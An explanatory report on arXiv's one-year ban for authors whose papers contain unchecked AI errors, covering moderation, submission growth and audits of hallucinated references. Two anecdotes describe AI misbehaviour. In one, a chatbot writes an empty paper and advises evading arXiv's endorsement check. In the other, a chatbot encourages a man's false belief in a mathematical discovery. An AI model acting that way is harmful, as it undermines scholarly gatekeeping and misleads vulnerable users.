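# arXiv's one-year ban for authors of papers with unchecked AI errors

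## What arXiv is and how a paper gets posted

arXiv (the name sounds like "archive") is a free website where researchers post their papers for anyone to read. Most of these papers are preprints: the authors have made them public before, or without, peer review, the process in which a journal or conference asks other specialists to judge a paper before accepting it. The site holds more than three million papers in physics, mathematics, computer science, quantitative biology, quantitative finance, statistics, electrical engineering and economics. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) describes it as the largest preprint server in the world. Authors pay nothing to post. A staff of nearly thirty runs the site on money from Simons Foundation International, member universities and laboratories, and donors.

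### Origins and standing

arXiv grew out of a postal custom. Steinn Sigurðsson, a professor of astronomy and astrophysics at Penn State and arXiv's scientific director, recalls it in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026). In the 1980s the major physics institutes put each week's preprints in an envelope and, because postage cost money, mailed them only to their friends. Harvard might send a single copy to Princeton, where people fought over it. Sigurðsson remembers sitting in a hallway as a graduate student, waiting for a professor to finish with the pile and throw it out.

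Then string theory became fashionable, and people in that field did not want to wait for papers to arrive by mail. Joanne Cohn, a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study, was emailing new papers to a list of colleagues, and the list had become cumbersome. At the Aspen Center for Physics in the summer of 1991, somebody suggested automating it. Paul Ginsparg, a physicist then at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had written the scripts by the next day.

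The system first ran on a computer under Ginsparg's desk and received about ten papers a month. It received 42,152 in October 2026. Computer science got its own section in 1998. Cornell University hosted arXiv from 2001, according to NISO (2026), a standards body for libraries and publishers. On 1 July 2026, arXiv left Cornell to become an independent nonprofit.

Nicola Jones's *ArXiv Grows Up* gives the usual reasons for posting a paper that no referee has approved: authors can lay an early claim to an idea, get comments on it, and reach readers who cannot get past a journal's paywall. Many journals allow or even encourage the practice. The claim is also dated, because arXiv gives each paper an identifier in the month it becomes public and will not backdate it.

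"Everybody in math and physics uses it," one scientist told Sheon Han for *Inside arXiv*, and physicists often read only the arXiv version of a paper. Sigurðsson cites several studies which found that most papers change little in peer review, though he also points out that a change as small as inserting the word "no" can reverse a claim.

Reputation stood in for peer review. The early users were professional researchers, who waited to post until they felt ready because colleagues would notice mistakes and remember who kept making them. That made posting on arXiv valuable, even to people with little to report. Ginsparg told Singh (2025), an ethnographer who studies how AI is changing scientific work, about some of these people, who pad their CVs with surveys that have no content or cite one another in loops to raise their citation counts.

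### From upload to announcement

To post a first paper on arXiv, a researcher registers an account and gets an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. An email address from a reputable university used to be enough, but arXiv has required a personal endorsement from first-time submitters since 21 January 2026 (Library Learning Space, 2026). The researcher sends a six-character code to the endorser, such as a thesis adviser, who enters it in a form on the site. The endorser must have written a certain number of papers in that area that were submitted between three months and five years ago. Endorsers do not referee the paper, but they should know the researcher or look at the manuscript, and they should refuse anyone unfamiliar with the basic facts of the field.

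The student then uploads the paper. arXiv prefers source files in LaTeX, the typesetting system most mathematicians and physicists use, and does not accept a PDF made from them. Under the *Submission Guidelines*, the site's software works out how to compile the files, builds the PDF and shows it to the student, who should check it along with the title and abstract. The student then grants arXiv an irrevocable licence to distribute the work, agrees to a code of conduct and submits. Every author named on the paper is responsible for all of it, including any passage that came from a language model (an AI system that generates text, such as the one behind ChatGPT).

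The paper now goes through automated and human checks. The student can follow its progress on an account page. According to arXiv's help page *Submission Status*, "processing" means that the software is still analysing the files, "submitted" means that the paper is in the queue for announcement, and "on hold" means that something needs a closer look.

The human check is usually short. If an established author's earlier papers went through without trouble, the next one normally passes too, Sigurðsson told CERN Courier; new authors get more attention. Most of the time the moderator, a volunteer expert in the subject, glances at the title and abstract, often recognises the names, and lets the paper through. Ginsparg calls this "career review", as opposed to peer review. An experienced moderator looks for signs that the author has not engaged with the field's literature, such as a claim that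 Einstein is wrong made with no awareness of why that is improbable. Moderators used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day. This is a sensible way to catch cranks, but a moderator who only glances at the abstract will not find a false reference.

A smaller share of papers goes on hold. Some are held for technical reasons, such as references that do not display properly or a scanned PDF that software cannot read. The rest are held because a moderator wants more time to review the content. The paper may belong in another category or fall outside arXiv's scope. It may be "completely deranged rubbish", in Sigurðsson's words, or just contain something odd that needs checking.

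Estimates of how long this takes vary. The 2025 version of the help page *Why is my submission on Hold?* gave 48 hours as the usual limit, while *Submission Status* warns of several days. By October 2026, the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council described delays of days or weeks for researchers submitting good papers, in a statement that Gault (2026) quoted in the technology publication 404 Media. This estimate is the most recent, and the chair has no obvious reason to exaggerate arXiv's slowness.

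After a hold, moderators may accept the paper as it is, move it to the category its readers follow, or decline it. They may decline a paper because it lacks originality or significance, contains plagiarism or falsified data, or is not really research (a course project, for instance, or a proposal for work that nobody has done yet). They may also decline it for carelessly prepared references. Moderators do not give feedback, so the author of a declined paper gets no referee's report, and can expect closer scrutiny next time. In some cases arXiv tells an author to build a record in conventional journals first and to submit only work that those journals have published.

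If all goes well, the student's paper appears the same evening. *Availability of submissions* gives the timetable: papers that arrive by 14:00 US Eastern time become public at 20:00, from Sunday to Thursday. A paper submitted on Friday morning appears on Sunday night, and one submitted late on Friday afternoon waits until Monday. Until the paper is public, which may be only six hours after submission, the student can pull it back and edit it without leaving a trace. After that, it is part of the permanent record. The authors can post a corrected version, and arXiv can mark a paper as withdrawn, but arXiv considers removing one only if the submitter had no legal right to grant the licence.

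### Moderators and section chairs

The moderators hold the highest degree in their field, usually a doctorate, and work unpaid. They numbered about 240 in 2025 and nearly 300 in October 2026. arXiv's staff and an advisory committee for the discipline approve each one. Moderators keep what they read confidential, as a journal's referees would. Authors may not contact them directly about a submission; all correspondence goes through arXiv's support desk.

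Each of arXiv's subject sections has an editorial committee headed by a researcher, the section chair. Section chairs seldom overrule a moderator on a paper's content, but they review complaints about procedure and confirm penalties. According to UKSG, an association of librarians and publishers, the chairs are the regular members of the Editorial Advisory Council under the structure arXiv adopted in 2023. The council acts as arXiv's editorial board, organising moderation and setting standards that are meant to be as uniform as possible across fields.

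Thomas G. Dietterich, a computer scientist and professor emeritus at Oregon State University, was an arXiv moderator in June 2020. That month AIhub (2020), a website about AI research, published a conversation in which he explained how the process worked. By April 2026 he chaired the computer science section, and arXiv's page for the *Computer Science archive* lists him at the head of a committee of fourteen. 404 Media gave him the same title in May.

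In October, however, Gault called Dietterich chair of the Editorial Advisory Council. In January, Library Learning Space had identified the chair as Ralph Wijers, an astronomer at the University of Amsterdam. Dietterich most likely succeeded him during 2026. Section chairs sit on the council, so Dietterich could hold both titles, but in May he was speaking as the head of one section. Cornell still had the final say over arXiv's policies at the time. Sigurðsson, whose post covers all the subject areas, explained the penalty to the press that summer.

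### Hallucinated references

The quick look at an abstract relied on the assumption that someone who writes like a researcher has probably done some research. Language models made that assumption less reliable. Ginsparg told Singh that the abstract and individual paragraphs of a machine-written paper could look reasonable, and that a reader noticed the problem only when trying to follow the logic. Finding bad logic takes an expert, and the author can dispute the finding. It is much easier to show that a cited paper does not exist, because anyone can search for it.

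Such references result from the way a language model produces text. The model builds a sentence piece by piece, each time picking a word or part of a word that is likely to come next, given the words so far and the patterns in its training text. That text includes a huge number of reference lists, so the model reproduces their form very well. Suppose a user wants a source for the claim that tired drivers misjudge distances. The model may start with a surname that often occurs in writing about sleep, add a co-author who often appears beside that surname, and then produce a typical title for the subject, a journal that prints such work, a volume and page numbers. Each piece is plausible, but the whole may not match any real paper. Unless the software also searches a database, nothing checks the finished reference against a list of real papers. For a famous paper, the most likely words are usually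 correct, because thousands of authors have cited it in the same form. The risk is greater in narrow subjects, where the training text contains few examples and the user may not know the literature well enough to notice an error.

CERN Courier (2026), in a July report on arXiv's rule, defines hallucinated references as citations to non-existent papers. This differs from the mistakes researchers have always made with years and names, such as copying a wrong entry from someone else's list or giving the preprint's date when they mean the journal version. A reader can still find those papers by searching for the title, and can judge whether they support the claim. When the cited paper doesn't exist, the claim loses whatever support the citation seemed to give it. A hallucinated reference also shows that nobody read the source, which a wrong year does not. Some cases are less clear. A real title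 under the wrong authors' names could come from a language model or from human error, so it proves less about how the authors worked.

On 14 May 2026, Dietterich (2026) announced on the social network X that arXiv would ban authors for one year if their paper contains incontrovertible evidence that they did not check a language model's output. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will post them.

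## The growth in submissions and the load on moderators

In March 2026, two months before Dietterich's announcement, arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in a month for the first time, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). In September it received 40,363. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on arXiv's blog, compares this with 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016.

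The monthly count took eight years to double, then only two to almost double again, which is growth of a little under 10% a year up to 2024 and about 40% a year since. Singh gives a count of 26,000 for September 2025, so most of the recent increase came in the second of the two years. arXiv's own numbers are safer to rely on than press figures for earlier years, which do not always agree with them. Times Higher Education, for example, puts the count at 5,000 in 2015, which is hard to reconcile with nearly 10,000 in a single month a year later.

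Submissions on artificial intelligence grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026. Gault reports this figure for computer science as a whole, but Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's recent restrictions, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI灌水稿激增* (2026), both report it for cs.AI, one category within computer science. They are almost certainly right. Submissions to the whole site only doubled, and computer science already made up much more than a fifth of them in 2024, so it could have grown sixfold only if other subjects had shrunk.

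### What more papers do to moderation

The moderators' work has probably grown faster than the number of papers, because some papers take far longer to check than others. A paper with a familiar author and a sensible abstract takes only a moment, but somebody has to read a paper that goes on hold. Ginsparg told Singh that arXiv's refusal rate was low and stable until 2023 and then climbed sharply. CERN Courier reported that by July 2026 the number of papers on hold had risen even faster than refusals. arXiv often refuses held papers after someone has read them.

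Suppose a moderator needs one minute for an ordinary paper and half an hour for a doubtful one. If 5 out of 100 papers are doubtful, checking all 100 takes about four hours. If 15 are doubtful, checking all 100 takes almost nine hours.

arXiv has found more moderators, but not enough to keep up. Dividing the September submissions by the number of moderators gives about 108 papers each in 2025 and about 135 each in 2026. In October 2026 the moderators were handling about 1,000 papers a day between them, according to remarks by Sigurðsson that the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026) relayed from the journal *Nature*. That is three or four papers each, which does not sound like much, and it is fewer than the ten to fifteen abstracts a day that moderators used to skim. But it is an average. A moderator for cs.AI has a very different week from one in a quiet corner of mathematics.

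Nearly 4,000 papers were waiting to go public at the time, or about four days' work at 1,000 papers a day. These figures don't quite fit together, because at that rate arXiv would have fallen more than 10,000 papers behind in September alone. The moderators may review more than 1,000 papers on busy days, or arXiv's staff may turn some submissions away first. The staff have their own backlog, since September's submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

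Researchers who submit good papers also face delays. In the statement that Gault quoted, Dietterich blamed the delays on a fairly small proportion of authors, who submit many poor papers and take up far more than their share of the moderators' time. Sigurðsson conceded that arXiv's new cap on submissions, in force since 1 October, was also delaying some sound work.

### How much of the growth comes from AI

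arXiv was growing quickly long before anyone could ask a chatbot for a paper. Its collection reached 500,000 papers in 2008 and a million in late 2014, and it had doubled again seven years later, according to Scientific American. If monthly submissions had kept growing after September 2024 at the average pace of the previous eight years, arXiv would have received about 24,700 in September 2026. It received over 15,000 more than that.

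AI probably accounts for much of the difference, but this is a rough estimate. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the earlier pace already includes almost two years of its use. More people also study AI now, so cs.AI would have grown somewhat even if no one had used AI to write papers.

Sigurðsson attributes the surge mainly to "AI slop", low-quality material mass-produced with AI. Boboris is more careful and points out that AI tools make some parts of research faster and easier. arXiv permits their use if authors disclose it and the paper meets the usual standards. According to the same post, many of the new submissions don't meet those standards, including thin papers on narrow questions, dense AI-written papers, and "salami" papers, in which authors split one study into several publications.

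*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) used two detection methods and found a substantial increase in machine-generated writing, both in review papers, which survey existing work and are the easiest kind to generate, and in other research papers. Machine-generated writing was more common in reviews, but arXiv receives so many more papers of other kinds that these included almost six times as many machine-generated papers. Detection scores don't measure the quality of the research, however. A chemist's report of a sound experiment may get the same score as a report of a fabricated one if the chemist used a language model to tidy the English.

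The monthly counts don't show how many of the added papers are bad. Avasthi argues that a researcher with AI tools and an automated laboratory can now get from a question to a result in days, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. If faster research of this kind explains most of the growth, arXiv mainly needs more capacity. The rise in rejections suggests that many of the new papers are poor, but it doesn't include the poor papers that moderators let through.

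### Submissions to one journal since ChatGPT

A journal is a better place to study this question because its editors keep the papers they reject and their reasons for rejecting them. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines all 6,957 papers submitted to the management journal *Organization Science* between January 2021 and February 2026. The researchers make up the journal's AI task force.

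The researchers ran each abstract through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text is AI-written on a scale from zero to one. To check the program, they looked at its results for papers from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which it classified as human-written. They also ran 230 full manuscripts through it and found that an abstract's score was a reasonable guide to the score for the rest of the paper on average, though not in every case.

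The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. About half of the earlier period came after ChatGPT's release, so the comparison may understate the change. The pandemic had produced a 20% rise. AI use explains nearly all of the 42% increase. Submissions with little or no AI writing became less common, and papers with more of it offset that decline and accounted for the growth. By February 2026, most authors were using AI in their writing to some degree.

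The writing also became harder to read. On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, which scores a text by the length of its words and sentences, the average abstract in January 2026 scored 1.28 standard deviations lower than in January 2021. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average 2026 abstract is harder to read than about nine in ten from 2021. Abstracts with more AI writing had more jargon and more nouns like "operationalization", though they were also more specific and contained less hedging.

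Long words do not make research bad, so the researchers also looked at editors' decisions on the 4,715 papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. An editor can reject a paper without sending it to reviewers, or can eventually invite the authors to revise it, which is the usual route to publication.

| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Refused without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
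| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light use of AI did not visibly harm a paper's prospects, but above 30% they got steadily worse. Gartenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that the editors were simply punishing writing they recognised as AI. However, the link between AI use and the editors' decisions was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared papers by the same author. So heavy use may not make a person's work worse, and people with weaker papers may just rely on AI more. In either case, editors still have to read these papers.

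### Why authors and paper mills want volume

Universities often count publications when they decide on jobs, promotions and bonuses, and language models make it easier to add to that count. Gartenberg and colleagues tested whether this incentive matters, based on a list of leading business journals that the University of Texas at Dallas uses to rank schools. After the ranking appeared in 2005, some schools began to publish much more in those journals, which suggests they were rewarding their staff for it. The researchers matched 48 of these schools with 48 others that had similar publication records before 2005 but responded less to the ranking.

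After ChatGPT's release, submissions with AI scores above 15% grew more at the schools that had responded to the ranking. The result was similar when schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, where the number of researchers has grown fastest, were excluded. The evidence is indirect because schools do not publish their incentives, and the researchers call the measure noisy. They conclude that AI, together with pressure to publish, is pushing academics towards "more rather than better research".

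The temptation is probably stronger on arXiv. An author who sends a weak paper to *Organization Science* may wait months for a rejection, whereas arXiv is free and can make a paper public the same evening. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that in computer science and AI, just having a complete paper on arXiv can confer status. Authors therefore have a reason to post there even if no journal accepts the work.

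Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship or citations on papers they have often fabricated, gain more directly. A mill with more papers has more author slots and citations to sell. If it posts ten preprints that each cite the same twenty papers by a client, the client gains 200 citations, and no referee has to approve the preprints. Anna Abalkina, a research integrity campaigner at the Free University of Berlin, told Times Higher Education that her research had found an increase in preprints posted to raise citation counts.

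Neither motive is new, but writing the papers used to take time. Boboris describes a "practical limit" on how many independent papers an author could produce before AI, which let moderators deal individually with the few who went far above it. That limit is now much higher. Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) mentions a researcher who needed 54 seconds to create a fake paper about an experiment he had never performed. A moderator could easily take longer than that to judge whether the paper is genuine.

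Established researchers also post more when they use AI. Gartenberg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kusumegi and colleagues, who found that authors who adopted AI uploaded 36% more preprints than those who did not, across arXiv and two other servers. The data ended in June 2024, when the tools were much weaker. But even if every arXiv author had increased their output by 36%, that would not account for the growth in submissions, which have nearly doubled since June 2024. Either AI now adds much more to each author's output or many of the papers come from people who did not post before.

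### Ginsparg's warning

In 2025 Ginsparg told Singh that the surge came primarily from new submitters, not from long-standing contributors "going to the dark side". He also called language models "an existential threat to the entire enterprise".

A conversation with his son on a hiking trail in the Adirondacks alarmed him most. His son asked how people outside research knew about arXiv, then took out his phone and asked a language model how to publicise a new theory of the universe. It produced an abstract and a complete LaTeX paper with figures and references but no technical content, followed by instructions for submitting the paper to arXiv. When the son asked whether his lack of expertise would be a problem, the model's response was to register with an institutional email address, which at the time could replace a personal endorsement. The exchange took less than five minutes.

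Some people follow such advice because they believe they have made a discovery, not to lengthen their CVs. Ginsparg mentioned a news story about a man who, after long encouragement from a chatbot, spent three weeks convinced that he had discovered a new branch of mathematics.

Ginsparg argues that polished prose is no longer a sign of effort, because anyone can get it from a language model. He even suspects that smooth prose could now be a reason for doubt. The results from *Organization Science* partly support him, since the papers with the most AI writing fared worst with editors. Their prose was harder to read, but it may still have seemed polished, because long words and abstract nouns can look scholarly to someone skimming.

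If moderators can no longer judge a paper at a glance, they have to follow its argument, which is close to peer review. arXiv has neither the people nor the mandate for that. It could hire reviewers and become a slow, expensive journal, or let the papers through and lose its readers' trust. Either would end the service that Ginsparg built. That has not happened so far, but in the year after his warning, submissions grew by more than half and arXiv began to limit how many papers each author could submit.

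## How often papers cite work that does not exist

In May 2026, Ginsparg, Zhao, Wang and three other researchers released *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the first large audit of hallucinated references to cover many disciplines. They checked 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025, and estimate that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 references to works that do not exist.

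The researchers took papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (a preprint server for biology), SSRN (mostly economics, law and other social science) and PubMed Central (a US government archive of biomedical papers). They used a random tenth of PubMed Central and left out its preprints, so that sample consists of papers from peer-reviewed venues.

### How the audit matches a reference

The software first extracts the title from each reference. Reference lists in some fields omit titles, and the researchers had to drop 18.2% of the references because they lacked one. The software then searches for the title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of academic papers, and compares it with the twenty closest results. It accepts a result if the titles differ by no more than three characters, if the longer title begins or ends with the shorter one, or if the differences come to at most a tenth of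 the two titles' combined length. A reference that lists this audit as "LLM hallucinations in the wild", without its subtitle, therefore still matches.

Many references fail this search because they point to news articles, policy documents and other sources that academic databases don't cover. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to identify these references, then discarded them. The first attempt to extract titles had also sometimes picked up the journal's name instead, so they used a language model to extract titles again and repeated the search. After this, 1.54% of the references still had no match.

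The last step is a search in Google Scholar, which covers more than the two databases. Google Scholar also creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so a hallucinated reference can get its own entry and appear to be real. The researchers therefore accepted such an entry only if it had at least three citations or its exact title appeared in at least three records.

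### Subtracting the errors that predate ChatGPT

A reference can fail all these searches and still be real. The software may have misread the title, or the work may be in a journal that no database covers. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a small and fairly steady share of references went unmatched every month, and the researchers treat this share as the normal level of error. They then estimate how far each later month exceeds it with a regression:

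unmatched = constant + month effect + venue effect + error

The left side is 1 if a reference has no match and 0 otherwise. The month effect is the change in the unmatched share since November 2022. The venue effect accounts for differences between the cited journals and conferences. Without it, an increase in citations to a poorly indexed journal would look like a rise in hallucinations.

Suppose 1.0% of references went unmatched in November 2022 and 1.4% in a later month, with the same mix of venues. The month effect is 0.4 percentage points. If papers from the later month contain a million references, the method estimates that 4,000 of them are hallucinated. But 14,000 references went unmatched that month, so each has only a 29% chance of being hallucinated (0.4 divided by 1.4). The method can estimate a total without showing that a particular author did anything wrong.

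Without such a baseline, an audit can go badly wrong. H. Kemal İlter of Bakırçay University reported in January 2026 that 17% of the references in 50 arXiv survey papers on language models could not be traced. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) retracted that figure in November. The software had read the references from PDFs, where lost spaces and stray text had corrupted many identifiers, and it had found no references in 16 of the papers. İlter then used the papers' LaTeX files and checked the doubtful cases by hand. Of 9,012 references to scholarly works, 13 (0.14%) were fabricated. None of those 13 was among the 939 references that the first version had counted as untraceable.

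Zhao and colleagues also read some arXiv papers from PDFs, but subtracting the baseline removes any error that was just as common in 2022.

### Why the estimate is probably too low

The researchers call their estimate conservative, mainly because the matching rules are generous. The software accepts a hallucinated title that closely resembles a real one. It also accepts a real title with invented authors, because it compares only titles. One of İlter's 13 cases is a citation of Self-Refine, a well-known paper, with a made-up list of authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. The audit would probably have accepted it under the rule about longer and shorter titles. The Google Scholar check can also accept a hallucinated reference that several papers have copied from one another.

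The estimate could also be too high. The researchers assumed that ordinary errors have stayed at their 2022 level, so anything else that has since made references harder to match would count as hallucination. For example, papers about AI now cite many blog posts and technical documents, and GPT-4o-mini will not have recognised all of them. The 2025 total is also partly a projection, because the researchers fitted an exponential curve to the months they had and extended it to December. Still, the share of unmatched references was steady for years and then rose sharply in all four collections from 2024, and it is hard to think of another change that would have affected law, biology and computer science at once.

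### Which papers and authors have the most

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, give the audit's estimates for each collection in 2025:

| Collection | References collected, 2020–2025 | Share hallucinated in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% |

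About one in 256 references on arXiv is hallucinated, compared with one in 52 on SSRN. arXiv's rate is an average over very different subjects. Its subfields with more AI-assisted writing tend to have more hallucinated references, but the correlation is moderate (0.44) and leaves most of the variation between subfields unexplained. Individual papers whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing, as measured by Pangram, also have higher rates.

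Papers by one author or a small team have more hallucinated references than papers by large teams, perhaps because fewer people look over the bibliography. People who cite hallucinated works also tend to be newcomers. Zhao and colleagues compared researchers whose papers had unmatched references with others who posted papers in the same month and field. The first group had published much less before 2023, but by 2025 they were publishing almost as much as the others. Their output must have grown unusually fast, which fits Ginsparg's impression that new submitters account for most of the surge.

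Many names in hallucinated references match no real researcher. Those that do tend to belong to people who already publish a lot and are highly cited, and more often to men. These names appear more often in a model's training text. If citation databases count such references, they add to the credit of already famous researchers for papers those researchers never wrote.

### How much moderators and journals catch

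Because arXiv's founder was on the team, the researchers could also study 30,981 papers that arXiv rejected between January 2022 and August 2025. By the end of that period, about 2.2% of the references in rejected papers were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators do not normally check references, so they probably rejected these papers for other faults that tend to come with careless citation.

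An estimated 78.8% of hallucinated references got past moderation, because arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects. Rejecting the worst papers removes the longest lists of hallucinated references, but most such references are in papers that look acceptable.

Journals also leave most hallucinated references in the papers they publish. The researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the published versions in PubMed Central, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The estimate leaves out preprints that journals rejected, so it doesn't measure everything that editors catch. The top tenth of biomedical journals by impact had clearly lower rates of hallucinated references and the bottom tenth clearly higher ones, but there was no steady trend in between.

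### The Lancet audit

Also in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* of biomedical papers. It also covers about 2.5 million papers, but all of them come from PubMed Central and date from January 2023 to February 2026.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Most references in the archive carry a number that identifies the cited paper in PubMed, the main index of medical research. The software looked up each number and compared the paper it found with the one named in the reference. If the two didn't match, and further filters did not explain why, it searched four databases for the cited title. The reference counted as fabricated if the title appeared in none of them, and otherwise as an ordinary error with the wrong number attached.

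Topaz's team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one. The share rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 between 1 January and 18 February 2026. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose faster, from about 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Most affected papers had one or two, but in one 2025 paper on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references the team could check were fabricated. All 18 were on the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors.

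The researchers do not blame language models for every case. Eleven papers in one surgical journal shared two core authors and 15 fabricated references, on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria, which looks more like the work of a paper mill. Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers, which is worrying because doctors often rely on reviews instead of reading the original studies. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

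### Why the two audits disagree

Topaz's one in 277 is a share of papers, while Zhao's 0.27% for PubMed Central, or one in 370, is a share of references, so the two results are less similar than they look. Topaz's team checked about 39 references per paper, and the rate they found in late 2025 works out to one fabricated reference in about 7,700. Zhao's rate for the same archive is about twenty times higher.

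The main reason is probably that Topaz's team could check only references with a PubMed number. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that this excluded 23% of references. A paper that does not exist has no PubMed number, so a reference to it could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's number. Most hallucinated references are therefore likely to be among those the team excluded. Zhao and colleagues searched for every reference with a title, whether or not it had an identifier.

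The standard of proof also differs. Topaz's team judged each reference separately, and a check found that 91% of those they called fabricated really were. They did not estimate how many they had missed, as Practical Neurology points out, so their count is best read as a minimum. Zhao's is a better guide to the size of the problem. Both counts rose steeply from 2024. Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026) also reports a rise in a smaller analysis of Dutch research, where the share of articles that cite non-existent work has increased sevenfold since ChatGPT's release.

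### What the conference studies found

Much of the most important work in computer science is published at conferences, whose proceedings are small enough for people to check suspicious references by hand. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the leading conferences on language technology. Their software found 4,104 references, spread over 2,950 papers, that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv but had no close match in the databases. The researchers then searched for the cited works by hand.

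The study confirmed at least one hallucinated reference in each of 295 papers. Twenty were from 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) and 275 were from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the six meetings, the share was 3.7%. The real numbers must be higher, because the study excluded references to most other journals and conferences.

Most of the software's flags were false alarms. Only about 5% of papers with one flagged reference turned out to contain a hallucinated one, compared with 77% of papers with four or more flags. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, the researchers could likewise confirm only 30 of 464 suspicious references as hallucinated.

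*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) has the cleanest comparison of papers from before and after ChatGPT. It covers every paper from the 2021 and 2025 editions of four high-performance computing conferences. A citation counted as "mysterious" if the cited title did not exist at the cited location, allowing for typos and other small errors. The 2021 papers had none. In 2025 there were 38, spread across 13 of 353 papers, with at least one at every conference. Some were rewordings of real titles, and others matched nothing at all. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but nobody disclosed using it for citations.

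A text with the title of one of the mysterious papers did exist on ResearchGate, a social network for academics. Somebody had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline. It had bullet points instead of paragraphs, and its figures were empty. The same profile later added 40 similar papers.

Results for the big AI conferences are harder to reconcile. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and had its staff check what the software flagged. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), the check found 100 hallucinated references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. *GhostCite* (2026) also reports about 1%, but for AI and security conferences from 2020 to 2025, and most of that period came before such references were common. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports a much higher rate,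 with at least two probably hallucinated references in about one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference.

The two estimates differ partly because Russinovich and colleagues also count real papers cited with a substantially wrong author list. Errors by their software, RefChecker, may also explain part of the gap. When Badalova and Mayr tested it on three documents, it caught 32 of 33 bad references but also flagged 36 of 71 good ones. Russinovich and colleagues must have screened out nearly all such false alarms, because their count usually included fewer than 1% of references. But with a count that small, even a few remaining false alarms per thousand references would inflate it considerably. The true share for NeurIPS probably lies between the two estimates.

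Conference organisers have since started to look for references to non-existent work, but have not eliminated them. Reviewers for ACL 2026 found many, and the conference rejected the papers that contained them. ACL (2026) reports that the final checks on accepted papers found over 100 more papers with such references.

### From a rate per reference to a rate per paper

A 0.39% rate of hallucinated references could affect a much larger share of papers, because each paper has many references. The average on arXiv is about 40. If each reference independently had a 0.39% chance of being hallucinated, the chance that all 40 were real would be 0.9961^40, or 85.5%. The other 14.5% of papers, about one in seven, would contain at least one hallucinated reference.

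That is far more than any of the conference studies found. Those studies missed some hallucinated references, but the formula also overestimates because references in the same paper are not independent. An author who pastes in one reference from a chatbot without checking it has probably pasted in others, so the hallucinated references are concentrated in fewer papers.

At a rate of 0.39%, 1,000 papers with 40 references each would contain 156 hallucinated references. These could be in 156 papers with one each or 52 papers with three each. The share of papers affected is therefore the rate multiplied by the number of references per paper, divided by the average number of hallucinated references in an affected paper.

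İlter's 50 surveys average 180 references each and contain 13 fabricated references in total. The simple formula predicts that about 11 of the surveys would contain at least one, but only four did, and two of those contained 11 of the 13.

Affected papers contained an average of 3.3 hallucinated references in İlter's sample, 2.9 in the study of high-performance computing and 1.4 in the *Lancet* audit. At these rates, 5% to 11% of arXiv papers from 2025 would contain at least one. The upper part of that range may be more realistic, since Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase came from papers where only a small fraction of references had no match. This is a rough calculation, and arXiv could ban far fewer authors than it suggests, because somebody first has to find the reference and prove that it is false.

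### How often language models invent references

These rates depend partly on the models and partly on whether authors check the models' output. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models date from 2024 to early 2026, and most are the smaller, cheaper versions that companies sell alongside their best ones. They gave 69,557 references, which Naser's software compared with three databases. The software scored each match out of 100, mostly on the title but also on the authors and year.

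| Model | Share without a match scoring 80 or more | Share without a match scoring 65 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
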